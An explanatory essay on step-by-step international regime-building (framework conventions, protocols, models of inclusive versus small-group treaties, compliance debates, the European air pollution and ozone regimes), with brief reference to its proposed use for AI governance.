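# From voluntary commitments to binding treaties: step-by-step regime-building and its use for AI

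## What step-by-step treaty-making is and why people favour it

Step-by-step treaty-making, or incrementalism, is a strategy in which governments facing a shared problem agree on modest measures first and add stronger obligations later. The first measure may be a public promise with no legal force, an exchange of information between armies, a joint scientific programme, or a treaty that sets goals and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Environmental negotiators have used this approach since the 1970s to address acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, and health officials adopted it for tobacco control. It is now under discussion for artificial intelligence (AI), where the first international steps were mostly declarations and voluntary codes, and some lawyers propose a general treaty that later agreements would fill in.

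Supporters of the strategy believe that early steps create the trust, information and institutions that binding rules later depend on. Strong agreements that followed weak ones are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that the weak ones helped bring them about.

### The terms

A regime is the set of rules, institutions and shared expectations by which states govern one issue, such as trade or whaling. The standard definition, which Keohane (1982) uses in *The demand for international regimes*, includes unwritten principles and norms as well as explicit rules. A treaty is narrower. It is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law and intended to be binding. An agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* of 1999, conventions, charters, agreements and protocols are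 all treaties if the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, while states often choose the word "declaration" because they want to announce an aspiration without binding themselves.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or a company that, unlike a treaty, creates no legal obligation. A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information, notice or access meant to show that a state is not preparing to attack or cheat. The classic example is telling a neighbour about a military exercise before it begins. Such measures can be voluntary or required by treaty.

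Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, distinguish four things people mean when they call a rule binding: its legal form, mandatory wording ("shall" rather than "should"), precision, and procedures for reviewing compliance or settling disputes. A rule often has some of these features without the others, so a voluntary rule can become law without constraining anyone more than before. The 1992 United Nations climate convention is legally a treaty, but on emissions it gave developed countries only an "aim" of returning to 1990 levels. Conversely, the World Bank's guidelines on foreign investment contain very detailed rules for calculating compensation after an expropriation, even though they are not legally binding.

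### From negotiation to amendment

Before treaty talks begin, somebody has to settle which states will take part, what they will discuss and in what forum, which can take years. Starting in the 1960s, the Nordic countries took the problem of cross-border air pollution from one organisation to another before an East–West forum produced the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in 1979 (Gehring 2007, *Treaty-making and treaty evolution*). Once talks open, environmental negotiators mostly work by consensus, so a text is accepted when nobody objects to it. They put disputed passages in brackets and resolve the objections one by one, so a single determined state can hold up a passage.

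Adoption fixes the text, and signature usually follows. By signing, a state signals that it is willing to go on and takes on a good-faith duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. For most large treaties, a state consents to be bound only when it ratifies, which gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Even a state that has ratified may not be bound yet, because most multilateral treaties enter into force only after a set number of states have consented, and some also require particular kinds of state to be among them. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases in 1997, and it entered into force in 2005.

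An amendment to a treaty normally needs its own ratifications and binds only the states that accept it, so successive amendments often bind different, overlapping groups of states. In November 2004, the four successive amendments to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances bound 175, 164, 121 and 84 of its 188 parties. A 1995 amendment to the Basel Convention that would ban hazardous waste exports from rich countries to poorer ones was still not in force in August 2006.

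Negotiators have found ways round some of this. They put technical detail in annexes that a majority can change, as whaling states did in 1946. They apply a treaty provisionally while states ratify it, which is how the postwar trade regime began. They start negotiating the next instrument before the last one has entered into force. They also pass recommendations first and turn them into law when support has grown. In 1983, the parties to the London Convention on dumping at sea recommended an end to the dumping of radioactive waste, and ten years later they made the ban legally binding.

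### What a framework convention contains

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets goals, general duties and institutions, and leaves most detailed duties to later treaties, usually protocols. International law has no official definition or fixed model of it (Matz-Lück, 2009, *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*), but the examples share certain parts, which Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, sort into three types of clause. The first type states the objectives of both the convention and the whole regime that is to grow from it. The second sets broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies, which are vague but bind the parties from entry into force. The third creates a conference of the parties, where member states meet regularly to review the treaty and negotiate additions, and a secretariat to do the administrative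 work. Most protocols are open only to states that have joined the parent convention.

The 1985 *Vienna Convention for the protection of the ozone layer* shows how little an initial treaty needs to contain. Its articles cover general obligations, research and observation, scientific and legal cooperation, the exchange of information, a conference of the parties, a secretariat, and the procedures for adopting protocols and amendments. It did not require any country to cut emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals because, as Gehring explains, the negotiating states could not agree on cuts. Five years later the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, reported that a future climate convention should generally follow the same format.

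The alternative is what lawyers call the piecemeal approach, in which a treaty regulates one part of a problem as it looks at the time of negotiation and has no mechanism for adding more. Borrowing a distinction from economics, Gehring compares a piecemeal treaty to a complete contract, which is meant to settle everything in advance, and a framework convention to an incomplete one, which deliberately leaves matters to be decided later. A complete contract becomes outdated when the problem changes faster than the text. Conservation treaties of 1940 for the Americas and 1968 for Africa had no institutions of their own to update them, and specialists came to call them "sleeping treaties". But single-issue treaties have a strength that framework conventions usually lack. Villalobos and Maas observe that treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to include their means of implementation in the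 agreement itself, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with its duty to accept safeguards.

Many treaties fall somewhere in between. The 1989 Basel Convention regulated shipments of hazardous waste in detail but left liability for damage to a later protocol. The 1976 Barcelona Convention on the Mediterranean was a pure umbrella treaty, except that states could ratify it only if they accepted substantive protocols at the same time. That condition deserves more attention than it gets, because it prevents governments from joining the undemanding part and putting off the rest.

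The Treaty Reference Guide describes protocols under a framework treaty as a simpler and faster way of making treaties. Matz-Lück disagrees, because a protocol is subject to the same law of treaties as any other agreement and so is not in itself easier to negotiate or more flexible. Villalobos and Maas also report Matz-Lück's argument that needing a framework convention is already a sign of political stalemate, and so a bad sign for the protocols that follow. The dates support Matz-Lück, since the time between a convention's entry into force and that of a later agreement under it varies too widely for the form of the treaty to set the pace. Under the climate convention, it was eleven years for Kyoto and twenty-two for the Paris Agreement. It was ten and twenty-one years for the two main protocols to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and four months for the ozone protocol.

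### How regimes grow

Bodansky and Diringer wrote their study for an American climate policy centre a year after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a binding climate treaty. They wanted to know what a slower route might look like. They found that trade, human rights and environmental regimes seldom start fully formed, and that they grow by deepening, broadening and integrating.

Deepening can mean stronger institutions, a move from voluntary to legal commitments, more precise rules, or stricter review. The European Court of Human Rights is a good example of stronger institutions. States adopted the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950 and took eight years to set up the court. It decided its first case two years later and found its first violation eight years after that. It had issued nine judgments by 1970, but by 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year. The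 parties to the convention on trade in endangered species created a standing committee in 1979, which later began recommending trade suspensions against persistent offenders, a power the treaty does not mention.

A regime broadens when it takes in new members or new subjects. The European Union began with a few states and a narrow economic remit. Starting small lets the founders write the rules they want and admit others once the arrangement has been shown to work. Political scientists have modelled this path formally. The human rights convention instead made its court's jurisdiction optional, and states accepted it one at a time until all had done so. Finally, integration merges scattered agreements. Governments adopted four separate treaties on the law of the sea in 1958 and decided fifteen years later to negotiate a single one. The trade regime did all of this as it grew from a provisional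 tariff agreement among 23 countries, with no organisation and no procedure for disputes, into the World Trade Organization.

In this account, depth is a property of rules and institutions. Other scholars use the word to mean how far an agreement changes states' behaviour from what it would have been otherwise, which is much harder to observe. The effect on behaviour matters for judging whether early steps work, and a regime's rules and institutions could deepen for decades with little such effect.

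Bodansky and Diringer say that regime growth is not inevitable, and they give examples of reversal, including the United Nations Security Council, whose authority over the use of force rose after the Cold War and then fell. In 2010 they thought the gradual path was the most politically promising one, but they did not call it the best. Most of their cases are regimes that grew, and they do not count the ones that stayed weak, so their study illustrates the pattern but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

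### Why an early step might cause a later one

According to *From public health to international law*, a 2000 article on possible tobacco protocols, the framework approach rests on the premise that dividing obligations into smaller pieces advances the overall goal. In *Pathways to international cooperation*, Abbott and Snidal (2009) argue that this might work because governments are often unsure how serious a problem is, what their partners can and will do, and how voters at home will react. A small step lets governments commit only as far as their knowledge justifies, and learn before they go further. The argument splits into five causal claims about what governments learn and how that changes the next negotiation, and each should leave distinct evidence in the history of a regime.

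One argument for step-by-step treaty-making is that states can learn from early steps which others keep their promises. Bodansky and Diringer hold that trust grows slowly, as an institution builds a record that states can judge. If so, states should make deeper commitments after seeing others comply, and hold back after breaches. The argument also holds only if keeping the early promises requires states to give something up and outsiders can check whether they do, since a government learns nothing about its rival from a promise that any rival would keep.

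Early steps may also produce shared facts. When states signed the 1979 air pollution convention, they agreed on little about how severe acid rain was, and they accepted monitoring and research instead of cuts. The joint monitoring programme calculated how much sulphur dioxide each European country sent to its neighbours and received from them, and negotiators later used the results to allocate emission targets. Evidence of this effect would be a government that changes position after a joint finding, or a later treaty based on the shared data.

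Step-by-step treaty-making also creates standing institutions. A conference of the parties keeps meeting, whereas a diplomatic conference dissolves when it ends, and anyone who wants another must organise it, pay for it and bargain over its agenda. Gehring argues that regular meetings keep steady pressure on reluctant governments, which face the same demands at every session. If this is right, later agreements should come out of the institutions that the early step created, and should come sooner than in comparable fields without them.

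The pressure may come from inside a country too. The climate convention required governments to compile inventories of their emissions and draw up national strategies, work that needs officials and gives campaigners something to cite. Bodansky and Diringer credit even non-binding arrangements with prompting domestic debate and domestic legislation. Evidence for this mechanism would be a lobby for stronger rules whose members owe their jobs, data or legal standing to the early step. (Opponents can organise around an early step as well, and the claim has to be net of that.)

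The most ambitious claim is that early steps change what states want. Gehring describes governments as "dragged into a collective learning process" from which they cannot easily escape. A country finds it awkward to refuse controls once an accepted method has shown that it exports pollution. Similarly, a country that has argued that a chemical has no substitutes can no longer do so once a joint assessment finds some. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a government has acquired a new aim or only run out of excuses. The clearest evidence of a new aim would be a state accepting costs it had earlier refused, while prices, technology and the party in power stayed the same.

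The opposing view is that the early step causes none of this. States that sign a weak agreement may already have been willing to act, and whatever made them willing, such as a scientific discovery, a cheaper technology or a change of government, may also have led to the strong agreement, which would then have come without the weak one. Critics add that a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one. Governments may treat its minimum duties as the most they need to do, or point to the talks when voters ask for action, while the institutions it created go on meeting and achieve little. Gehring cites Lawrence Susskind, a scholar of environmental negotiation, who in 1994 called the convention-and-protocol approach "fundamentally flawed", and Villalobos and Maas, who favour a framework convention for AI, concede that such treaties can produce "empty institutions" and delay urgent measures.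 This second objection is more serious, because a treaty that replaces action states would otherwise have taken is worse than no treaty, while one that only records their willingness wastes little more than the diplomats' time.

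## Models and tests of whether weak agreements grow stronger

States that cannot yet get the strong treaty they want can build up to it in two ways. They can bring everybody in on weak terms and strengthen them later, as most framework conventions do, or a few keen states can set strong terms among themselves and admit the rest as they become willing. Political scientists have used voting models to compare the two routes, and economists have studied how partners who distrust each other can gradually raise the stakes. The models give fairly clear answers, but evidence from real treaties is much harder to interpret, mainly because states choose which treaties to join.

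### Everyone at once, or the keenest first

Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their founders hope to have eventually. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, looked for a rational reason for starting small. Their argument is easiest to follow with an example of 31 states, ranked from the keenest on cooperation to the most reluctant. Each state has a preferred level of cooperation and likes the treaty less the further it is from that level in either direction. Any change to the treaty needs a two-thirds majority, which is 21 votes.

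Under this rule, a treaty is stable at any level between those preferred by the 11th and the 21st state. At the 11th state's preferred level, only twenty states want a weaker treaty, one vote short of the number needed to change it. At the 21st state's preferred level, only twenty want a stronger one. A treaty that starts within this wide band therefore stays at its starting level, which depends on which states negotiated it.

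An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 31 states are negotiating a treaty that sets a percentage cut in some pollutant. The keenest state wants a cut of 31 per cent, the next wants 30, and so on down to 1. If all 31 negotiate together, they will probably settle near the 16 per cent that the middle state prefers. Then the problem gets worse, or the technology gets cheaper, and every state comes to want five points more. Twenty states now want a cut of more than 16 per cent, but the treaty stays the same because changing it takes 21 votes and the 21st state wants exactly 16. From then on, the treaty's cut rises only as fast as the cut the 21st state wants.

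If the ten keenest states start alone, before preferences have changed, they settle on a cut of about 26 per cent. If they admitted the other 21 states the next day, the newcomers would have just enough votes to weaken the treaty, but to no lower than 21 per cent, the level the 11th state prefers. If the founders instead wait until every state wants a cut five points deeper, the 26 per cent cut survives, because the 11th state now prefers that level. The same 31 states, with the same preferences and voting rule, end up with a cut of 26 per cent by this route and 16 per cent by the other.

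The example does not explain why the most reluctant state, which now wants a cut of 6 per cent, would join a treaty that demands 26. It would need some benefit that outsiders do not get. The European Community could offer access to its market, but countries that clean up their air cannot keep the clean air from their neighbours. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom thought that security was the field least suited to the strategy. The reason, according to Downs (1998) in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, is that the small agreement has to bring substantial benefits by itself, and an arms agreement may bring few if it leaves out the states that everyone else is worried about.

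Other scholars think that the choice between a broad treaty and a deep one arises partly from asking every member for the same thing. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, credit Michael Gilligan with the point that the dilemma disappears once members' obligations can differ. They also cite Scott Barrett's argument that side payments can achieve full participation when each new member lowers the others' costs. In their own model, founders have to offer more in total when terms are uniform. If three states would join in return for benefits worth 1, 2 and 9, a founder who must make everyone the same offer has to offer 9 to each, or 27 in all, while separate deals would total 12. But each separate deal has to be negotiated, and a hundred countries dealing in pairs would need 4,950 of them. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the uniform part of a regime will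 usually be shallow, and that founders will get depth through individual deals with the states that find compliance most burdensome, or by leaving those states out.

### Whether taking part changes what states want

In the 31-state example, preferences become more cooperative for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The case for inclusive agreements rests largely on the opposite assumption, that taking part changes governments' minds. Downs calls the scholars who hold this view transformationalists and lists four design rules that follow from it. Membership should be universal or nearly so. The first obligations should be soft, with few targets or deadlines. Decisions should require near-unanimity. Members should deal with non-compliance through negotiation, without coercion. Transformationalists think that strong enforcement does harm because it scares off hesitant states and makes members treat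 each other as adversaries.

Downs doubts that discussion is the main reason agreements grow stronger, and gives more weight to changes in relative prices, which often follow a new technology. The Paris Commission, which dealt with marine pollution in the north-east Atlantic, banned oil-based drilling muds much more easily because water-based substitutes had become available. Reconnaissance satellites helped arms control by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. Talks can also go on for decades without changing anyone's position, as they had over Cyprus and between the two Koreas. Waiting for reluctant states can also hold back the others. France and Germany could have brought Britain into the first European Community on terms weak enough for Britain to accept, but Downs asks how long discussion would then have taken to persuade Britain to support integration, and how much more slowly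 the Community would have developed.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tested their model on twenty environmental agreements and on the growth of trade in the European Community between 1958 and 1992, as it expanded from six members to twelve. Downs's article previews a similar test, which Downs, Danish and Barsoom published in 2000 as *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*. They started with fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed, and identified fourteen inclusive ones, which followed all four design rules at the outset, and seven that began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The median inclusive agreement achieved significantly less cooperation than the median of the seven, and nearly a third of the inclusive agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members. The seven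 also attracted newcomers despite their stronger enforcement, increasing their membership by 308 per cent on average.

Twenty-one agreements is a small sample, and a group that starts with five members needs only fifteen more to grow by 300 per cent. More seriously, states did not choose these designs at random. They accept strict enforcement early when they already care about a problem and can afford to solve it. Otherwise they settle for a soft, universal agreement, so the fourteen inclusive agreements may have achieved less because their problems were harder. The figures are evidence against the idea that soft, inclusive agreements reliably deepen, but they do not show whether a small, strict agreement was possible in those fourteen cases.

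### Small stakes between partners who distrust each other

The voting model assumes that states know what the others want and will keep their word. States are often unsure of both, and a common argument for a modest first step is that it tests a partner while little is at stake. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which each side knows its own character but not the other's. The partners set the stakes together, and at each stage each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start with low stakes and learn about each other as they go. In a companion paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson found that two good partners can reach cooperation this way however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

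Another invented example shows why this works and how it can fail. A government thinks there is an even chance that its partner is trustworthy. If both cooperate, each gains the stake. If the partner betrays, the victim loses twice the stake, the betrayer gains one and a half times the stake, and the relationship ends. A full deal, with a stake of 1, would lose the government 0.5 on average, because it is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 2.

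Suppose instead that the two sides first try a deal with a stake of 0.2, and move to the full deal only if the first goes well. If an untrustworthy partner betrays at the first opportunity, the government loses 0.4 in half of all cases. In the other half, it gains 0.2 from the first deal and then 1 from the full one. The expected value is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = +0.4, so starting with the small deal turns an expected loss into an expected gain.

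But an untrustworthy partner who thinks ahead will behave well in the small deal. Betraying at once brings it 0.3, while cooperating first and betraying in the full deal brings 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7. The government gains 0.2 in the first round from either kind of partner, so it learns nothing about which kind it faces, and in half of all cases it loses 2 in the second round. The expected value becomes 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 1.8 = −0.3. This is slightly better than starting with the full deal, but only because of the first-round gain.

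How large would the first step have to be to expose a bad partner? By betraying in the first round, the partner gains an extra half of the first stake and gives up 1.5 in the second round. Call the first stake *s*, and let δ be the weight that the partner gives to the second round, which is low if the partner is impatient or doubts that a second round will happen. The partner betrays at once only if

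0.5*s* > 1.5δ, that is, if *s* > 3δ.

A first stake of 0.2 therefore exposes only a partner that gives the second round a weight below one-fifteenth. A stake of 0.6 would expose any partner below one-fifth, but the government would then lose 1.2 instead of 0.4 if the partner betrayed it early. Steps with low stakes reveal little about a partner's intentions, because even a partner with bad intentions gives up little by behaving well in them.

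How fast the stakes rise also matters. In the best arrangements in Watson's companion paper, good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly. They do so more slowly under the strict condition of the 1999 model, which allows for partners who renegotiate their plan along the way. Governments can nearly always reopen a timetable, so the slower version is probably closer to diplomacy. Firms have a similar problem with suppliers they do not know, and can place a trial order first. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, connect the decision to start small with the risk involved, the cost of searching for another partner and the use of monitoring, which ought to matter at least as much between states.

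Small steps can also help when nobody's character is in doubt. In economists' models of gradual contribution, each side makes contributions to a joint project that are hard to reverse. In mutual disarmament, for example, if each side scraps a few missiles and waits for the other to do the same, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Each side continues because it expects further instalments from the other, so the arrangement is weakest near the end, when few remain.

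### What a good record of compliance shows

States appear to keep most of their treaty promises, but an earlier article by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), argues that this may show only that governments promise little. A state can easily keep a promise to do what it would have done anyway. The deeper a treaty is, meaning the more it changes behaviour, the more a state can gain by cheating. Deterring a violation that would save a state twenty million dollars takes a larger penalty than deterring one that would save it two million. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom therefore expected deep cooperation to need strong enforcement, and saw little reason to think that good conduct under shallow treaties would carry over to deep ones.

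They were arguing mainly with Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had set out the opposite case in *On Compliance* (1993) and developed it in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). Chayes and Chayes held that states seldom break treaties on purpose, and that most violations result from ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to carry out their promises, and the time that large social and economic changes take. They favoured better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They pointed out that international bodies rarely punish states, yet states mostly comply with treaties. If they are right, a young regime loses little by having no sanctions, and can grow through practice and assistance.

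Downs replies that punishment is also rare when the threat of it works, so its rarity is no evidence for either side. Ambiguity may be deliberate, since negotiators who cannot agree sometimes choose wording that lets each claim success. Limited capacity is partly a choice, because governments decide how much money and supervision to give the officials who carry out a treaty. If a government that violates a treaty receives extra money in response, other governments may conclude that compliance is not very urgent.

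To get beyond this stalemate, Downs and two colleagues examined the enforcement provisions in the same fifty environmental agreements. Thirty-five had none, or only non-binding arbitration. Five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers then scored every agreement for strength of enforcement and for depth, and found a correlation of 0.74. However, they measured depth as the change in behaviour since states had signed, so they counted every later change as the treaty's effect, including changes that came from cheaper technology. Stricter enforcement went with larger changes in behaviour in these agreements, but the correlation doesn't show which produced the other.

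The history of the trade regime is better evidence that states want enforcement before they make deeper commitments. In the Uruguay Round, which created the World Trade Organization, governments agreed to large cuts in trade barriers and also ended the losing side's power to veto a ruling. Downs concludes from the record of the talks that governments would not have reached an agreement without that change.

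Some agreements need no enforcement because, as with rules for handling emergencies at sea, no state gains by breaking them once they are agreed. Downs expects new regimes to begin with such agreements, or with statements of principle, because mistrust is highest at the start, and cites the early agreements of two Asian and Pacific organisations, ASEAN and APEC. A regime can therefore have full compliance for years and face its first real test only when somebody proposes to deepen it. Chayes and Chayes could still be right that the habits and expertise built up in those years help a regime to pass that test, but the compliance rate alone would not show it.

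### The European air pollution convention

The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution began about as softly as a treaty can. Its parties promised to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce" air pollution. Over the next twenty years they added eight protocols, whose dates Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, sets out. Two protocols of 1998 dealt with heavy metals and with long-lasting organic pollutants. The other six were these:

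| Protocol | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Main obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (EMEP) | 1984 | 1988 | Share the cost of joint monitoring |
| Helsinki | 1985 | 1987 | Cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| Sofia | 1988 | 1991 | Bring nitrogen oxides back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Geneva | 1991 | 1997 | Meet one of three targets for volatile organic compounds, most often a 30% cut by 1999 |
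| Oslo | 1994 | 1998 | Keep sulphur below national ceilings that reflect cost and damage to ecosystems |
| Gothenburg | 1999 | 2005 | Keep four pollutants below national ceilings |

On paper, this is the progress supporters of early steps hope for. Later protocols set a ceiling for each country instead of a flat percentage cut, and one protocol covered four pollutants instead of one. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007) point out in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* that Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol but signed the Oslo Protocol.

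Progress has been slower since. An amended Gothenburg Protocol entered into force only in October 2019, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate protocol*, and the parties are now negotiating another revision. The negotiations have reopened the question of whether rules should be voluntary or binding. At a meeting in December 2025, the United Kingdom argued that a technical annex on ammonia from farming should be voluntary guidance, while other delegations wanted to keep it as a formal annex. According to *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*, an account of the meeting by the campaign group AirClim, agreement is unlikely before the end of 2027.

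A list of protocols is no proof that they cleaned the air. States that ratified the Helsinki Protocol did cut their sulphur emissions substantially, but they might have done so anyway. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, presents a formula that makes the comparison explicit. A regime's effectiveness is

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR),

where AP is the actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the states could have achieved together. If countries cut a pollutant by 30 per cent, would have cut it by 20 per cent anyway, and could at best have cut it by 60 per cent, the regime scores 10/40, or 0.25. Nobody can observe NR, and everything depends on how a researcher estimates it.

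The obvious way to estimate what parties would have done without the treaty is to look at states that stayed out, but this comparison is prone to selection bias. States decide for themselves whether to ratify, and a state whose emissions are already falling can ratify with little extra effort. Parties will then cut emissions more than non-parties even if the treaty has no effect.

The two versions of Aakvik and Tjøtta's study show how much the estimated effect of a protocol depends on the correction for this bias. Both cover thirty European countries from 1960 to 2002 and use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in emissions among ratifying states, before and after a protocol, with the change among other states over the same years. In the 2007 version, the Helsinki Protocol reduced sulphur emissions by about 3 per cent a year and the Oslo Protocol by about 4 per cent. In the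 published article, *Do collective actions clear common air?* (2011), they gave each country its own curved trend and counted only departures from that trend as effects of a protocol. They found no significant effect of either protocol.

Isaksen thinks that this correction removed the effect along with the bias. If a protocol gradually lowers a country's emissions, a curve fitted to the country's whole history will include that decline, leaving no effect to attribute to the protocol. Isaksen instead used the synthetic control method. For each ratifying country, this method finds a weighted mixture of countries outside the protocol whose emissions followed nearly the same path before the starting date, then checks whether the real country and the mixture diverge afterwards. With 1980 as the starting date for the Helsinki Protocol, ratifying countries' sulphur emissions were on average 23 per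 cent below those of their synthetic counterparts after five years and 22 per cent below after ten. The ten-year figures were 18 per cent for the Sofia Protocol and 20 per cent for the Geneva Protocol. The journal version, Isaksen (2020), reached the same overall conclusion.

However, the whole sulphur gap appeared between 1980 and 1985, and the Helsinki Protocol opened for signature only in July 1985. When Isaksen measures the effect from 1987, the year the protocol entered into force, it is small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen suggests that governments acted in anticipation. The 1979 convention was aimed chiefly at sulphur, so they may have expected binding targets, and if they knew that 1980 would be the baseline, they had a reason to cut early because those cuts would count towards the target. If so, the soft framework changed behaviour before any binding target existed, which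 would be strong evidence for starting with weak agreements.

The same dates fit selection equally well. As Isaksen notes, countries whose emissions were falling in the early 1980s may have been the ones that chose to ratify. A synthetic control matches a country's path up to the starting date but cannot account for unrelated changes afterwards. France, which ratified in 1986, opened dozens of nuclear reactors during the 1980s under a programme to reduce its dependence on oil. Isaksen also had to exclude Germany, Poland and the former Soviet states because political upheaval would have distorted the comparison, so the estimate omits some of Europe's heaviest polluters. The study is still the more convincing one of the Helsinki Protocol because it shows why the 2011 result was zero, but its evidence that ratifying countries did unusually well is stronger than its evidence that the convention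 was the reason.

The Oslo Protocol looks weaker, despite its more sophisticated ceilings. Isaksen reports a 2003 study in which Michael Finus and Tjøtta used a numerical model to estimate how much each country would have cut sulphur if it had considered only its own interests. The Oslo targets were very close to those levels. If the model is right, the protocol was the kind of shallow promise that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described, even though the regime had been deepening on paper for fifteen years.

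Selection affects the choice of cases as well as the membership of each treaty. Researchers can study only the regimes that states managed to create, because failed negotiations leave little to measure. Young describes two databases that at least go beyond the famous successes. In one, which covers 37 cases, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35 per cent played a significant part in solving the problem. In the other, which covers 172 cases, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem had improved, a figure that leaves out problems that stayed the same or got worse. Young also found that the available evidence does not support the common assumption that states comply better with an agreement once it is legally binding. States that insist on a binding agreement may often have to accept less demanding terms.

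## Ozone: from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol

The ozone regime is the standard example of a weak first treaty followed by a strong one. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 without agreeing to cut anything. By 1992 they had agreed to end almost all production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

### From spray cans to Montreal

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up into the stratosphere. Sunlight breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up, since cheap alternatives existed. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and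 Sweden took similar steps. The European Community did less, capping its capacity to produce the two main CFCs in 1980 and calling for a 30 per cent cut in their use in spray cans.

These early national steps made an international agreement harder to reach. When the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) opened treaty talks in 1982, the countries with aerosol bans came to favour a worldwide aerosol ban, while the Community favoured a worldwide cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing what it had already done. European producers had spare capacity, so a cap would have let them expand for years, and an aerosol ban would not have affected the growing American use of CFCs in other products. Neither side gave way, and the convention they adopted on 22 March 1985 contained no controls. The same conference passed a resolution asking UNEP to continue the talks, aiming for a protocol by 1987.

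Eight weeks later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third. Atmospheric models had not predicted so large a loss, and scientists did not yet agree on its cause.

When formal talks resumed in December 1986, the United States wanted a freeze followed by the near-elimination of CFCs, and the Community would consider only a much smaller cut. They settled on a cut of half, in the protocol adopted at Montreal on 16 September 1987. Gehring notes that 58 states and the Community attended the conference but only 25 states and the Community signed at once, though these included most of the major polluters. The parties then tightened the rules repeatedly. The main deadlines for developed countries were these:

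| Meeting | CFCs, compared with 1986 | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut in 1993, 50% cut in 1998 | Freeze on halons in 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 | End of halons and carbon tetrachloride in 2000, and of methyl chloroform in 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut in 1994, 100% in 1996 | End of halons in 1994, and of carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform in 1996; freeze on methyl bromide in 1995; limits on HCFCs from 1996, ending in 2030 |
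| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Cuts in HFCs from 2019, reaching 85% in 2036 |

Halons are used in fire extinguishers. HCFCs and HFCs are substitutes for CFCs. HCFCs do less damage to ozone, and HFCs do almost none but are powerful greenhouse gases. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got a ten-year delay on the original controls and later deadlines for most of the other controls. Some essential uses were exempt.

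### How the parties tightened the rules

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can change the size or timing of cuts in chemicals already on its lists through a procedure called adjustment, which is faster than an amendment because states do not have to ratify it. If the parties fail to reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote, and since the London Amendment the majority must also include most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every party six months after the official notice, including any that voted against it. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of being outvoted changes how a reluctant government negotiates.

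In London in June 1990, the parties agreed on both an adjustment and an amendment to the protocol. The adjustment, which sped up the CFC timetable, bound all parties by March 1991. The amendment, which added new chemicals and a permanent fund, did not come into force until August 1992. Adjustment works only because the parties consented to the procedure when they joined, so the protocol's negotiators had to win agreement to future tighter controls before anyone knew how tight they would be.

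The protocol also requires the parties to review its controls at least every four years in light of expert assessments. Three panels now prepare these assessments, covering atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The Ozone Secretariat's *Synthesis of the 2022 assessment reports of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2023) brings together one round of them. The first review began informally almost as soon as the Montreal conference ended, more than a year before the protocol entered into force. Expert panels reported to the working group that was revising the protocol, and government delegations went through the findings before negotiating new cuts. In *International Environmental Regimes*, Gehring argues that negotiators need a shared reading of the evidence more than a high degree of scientific certainty.

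The technology panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs. They knew which CFC uses factories could give up and how soon, so governments could not easily claim that no substitutes existed.

### Trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund

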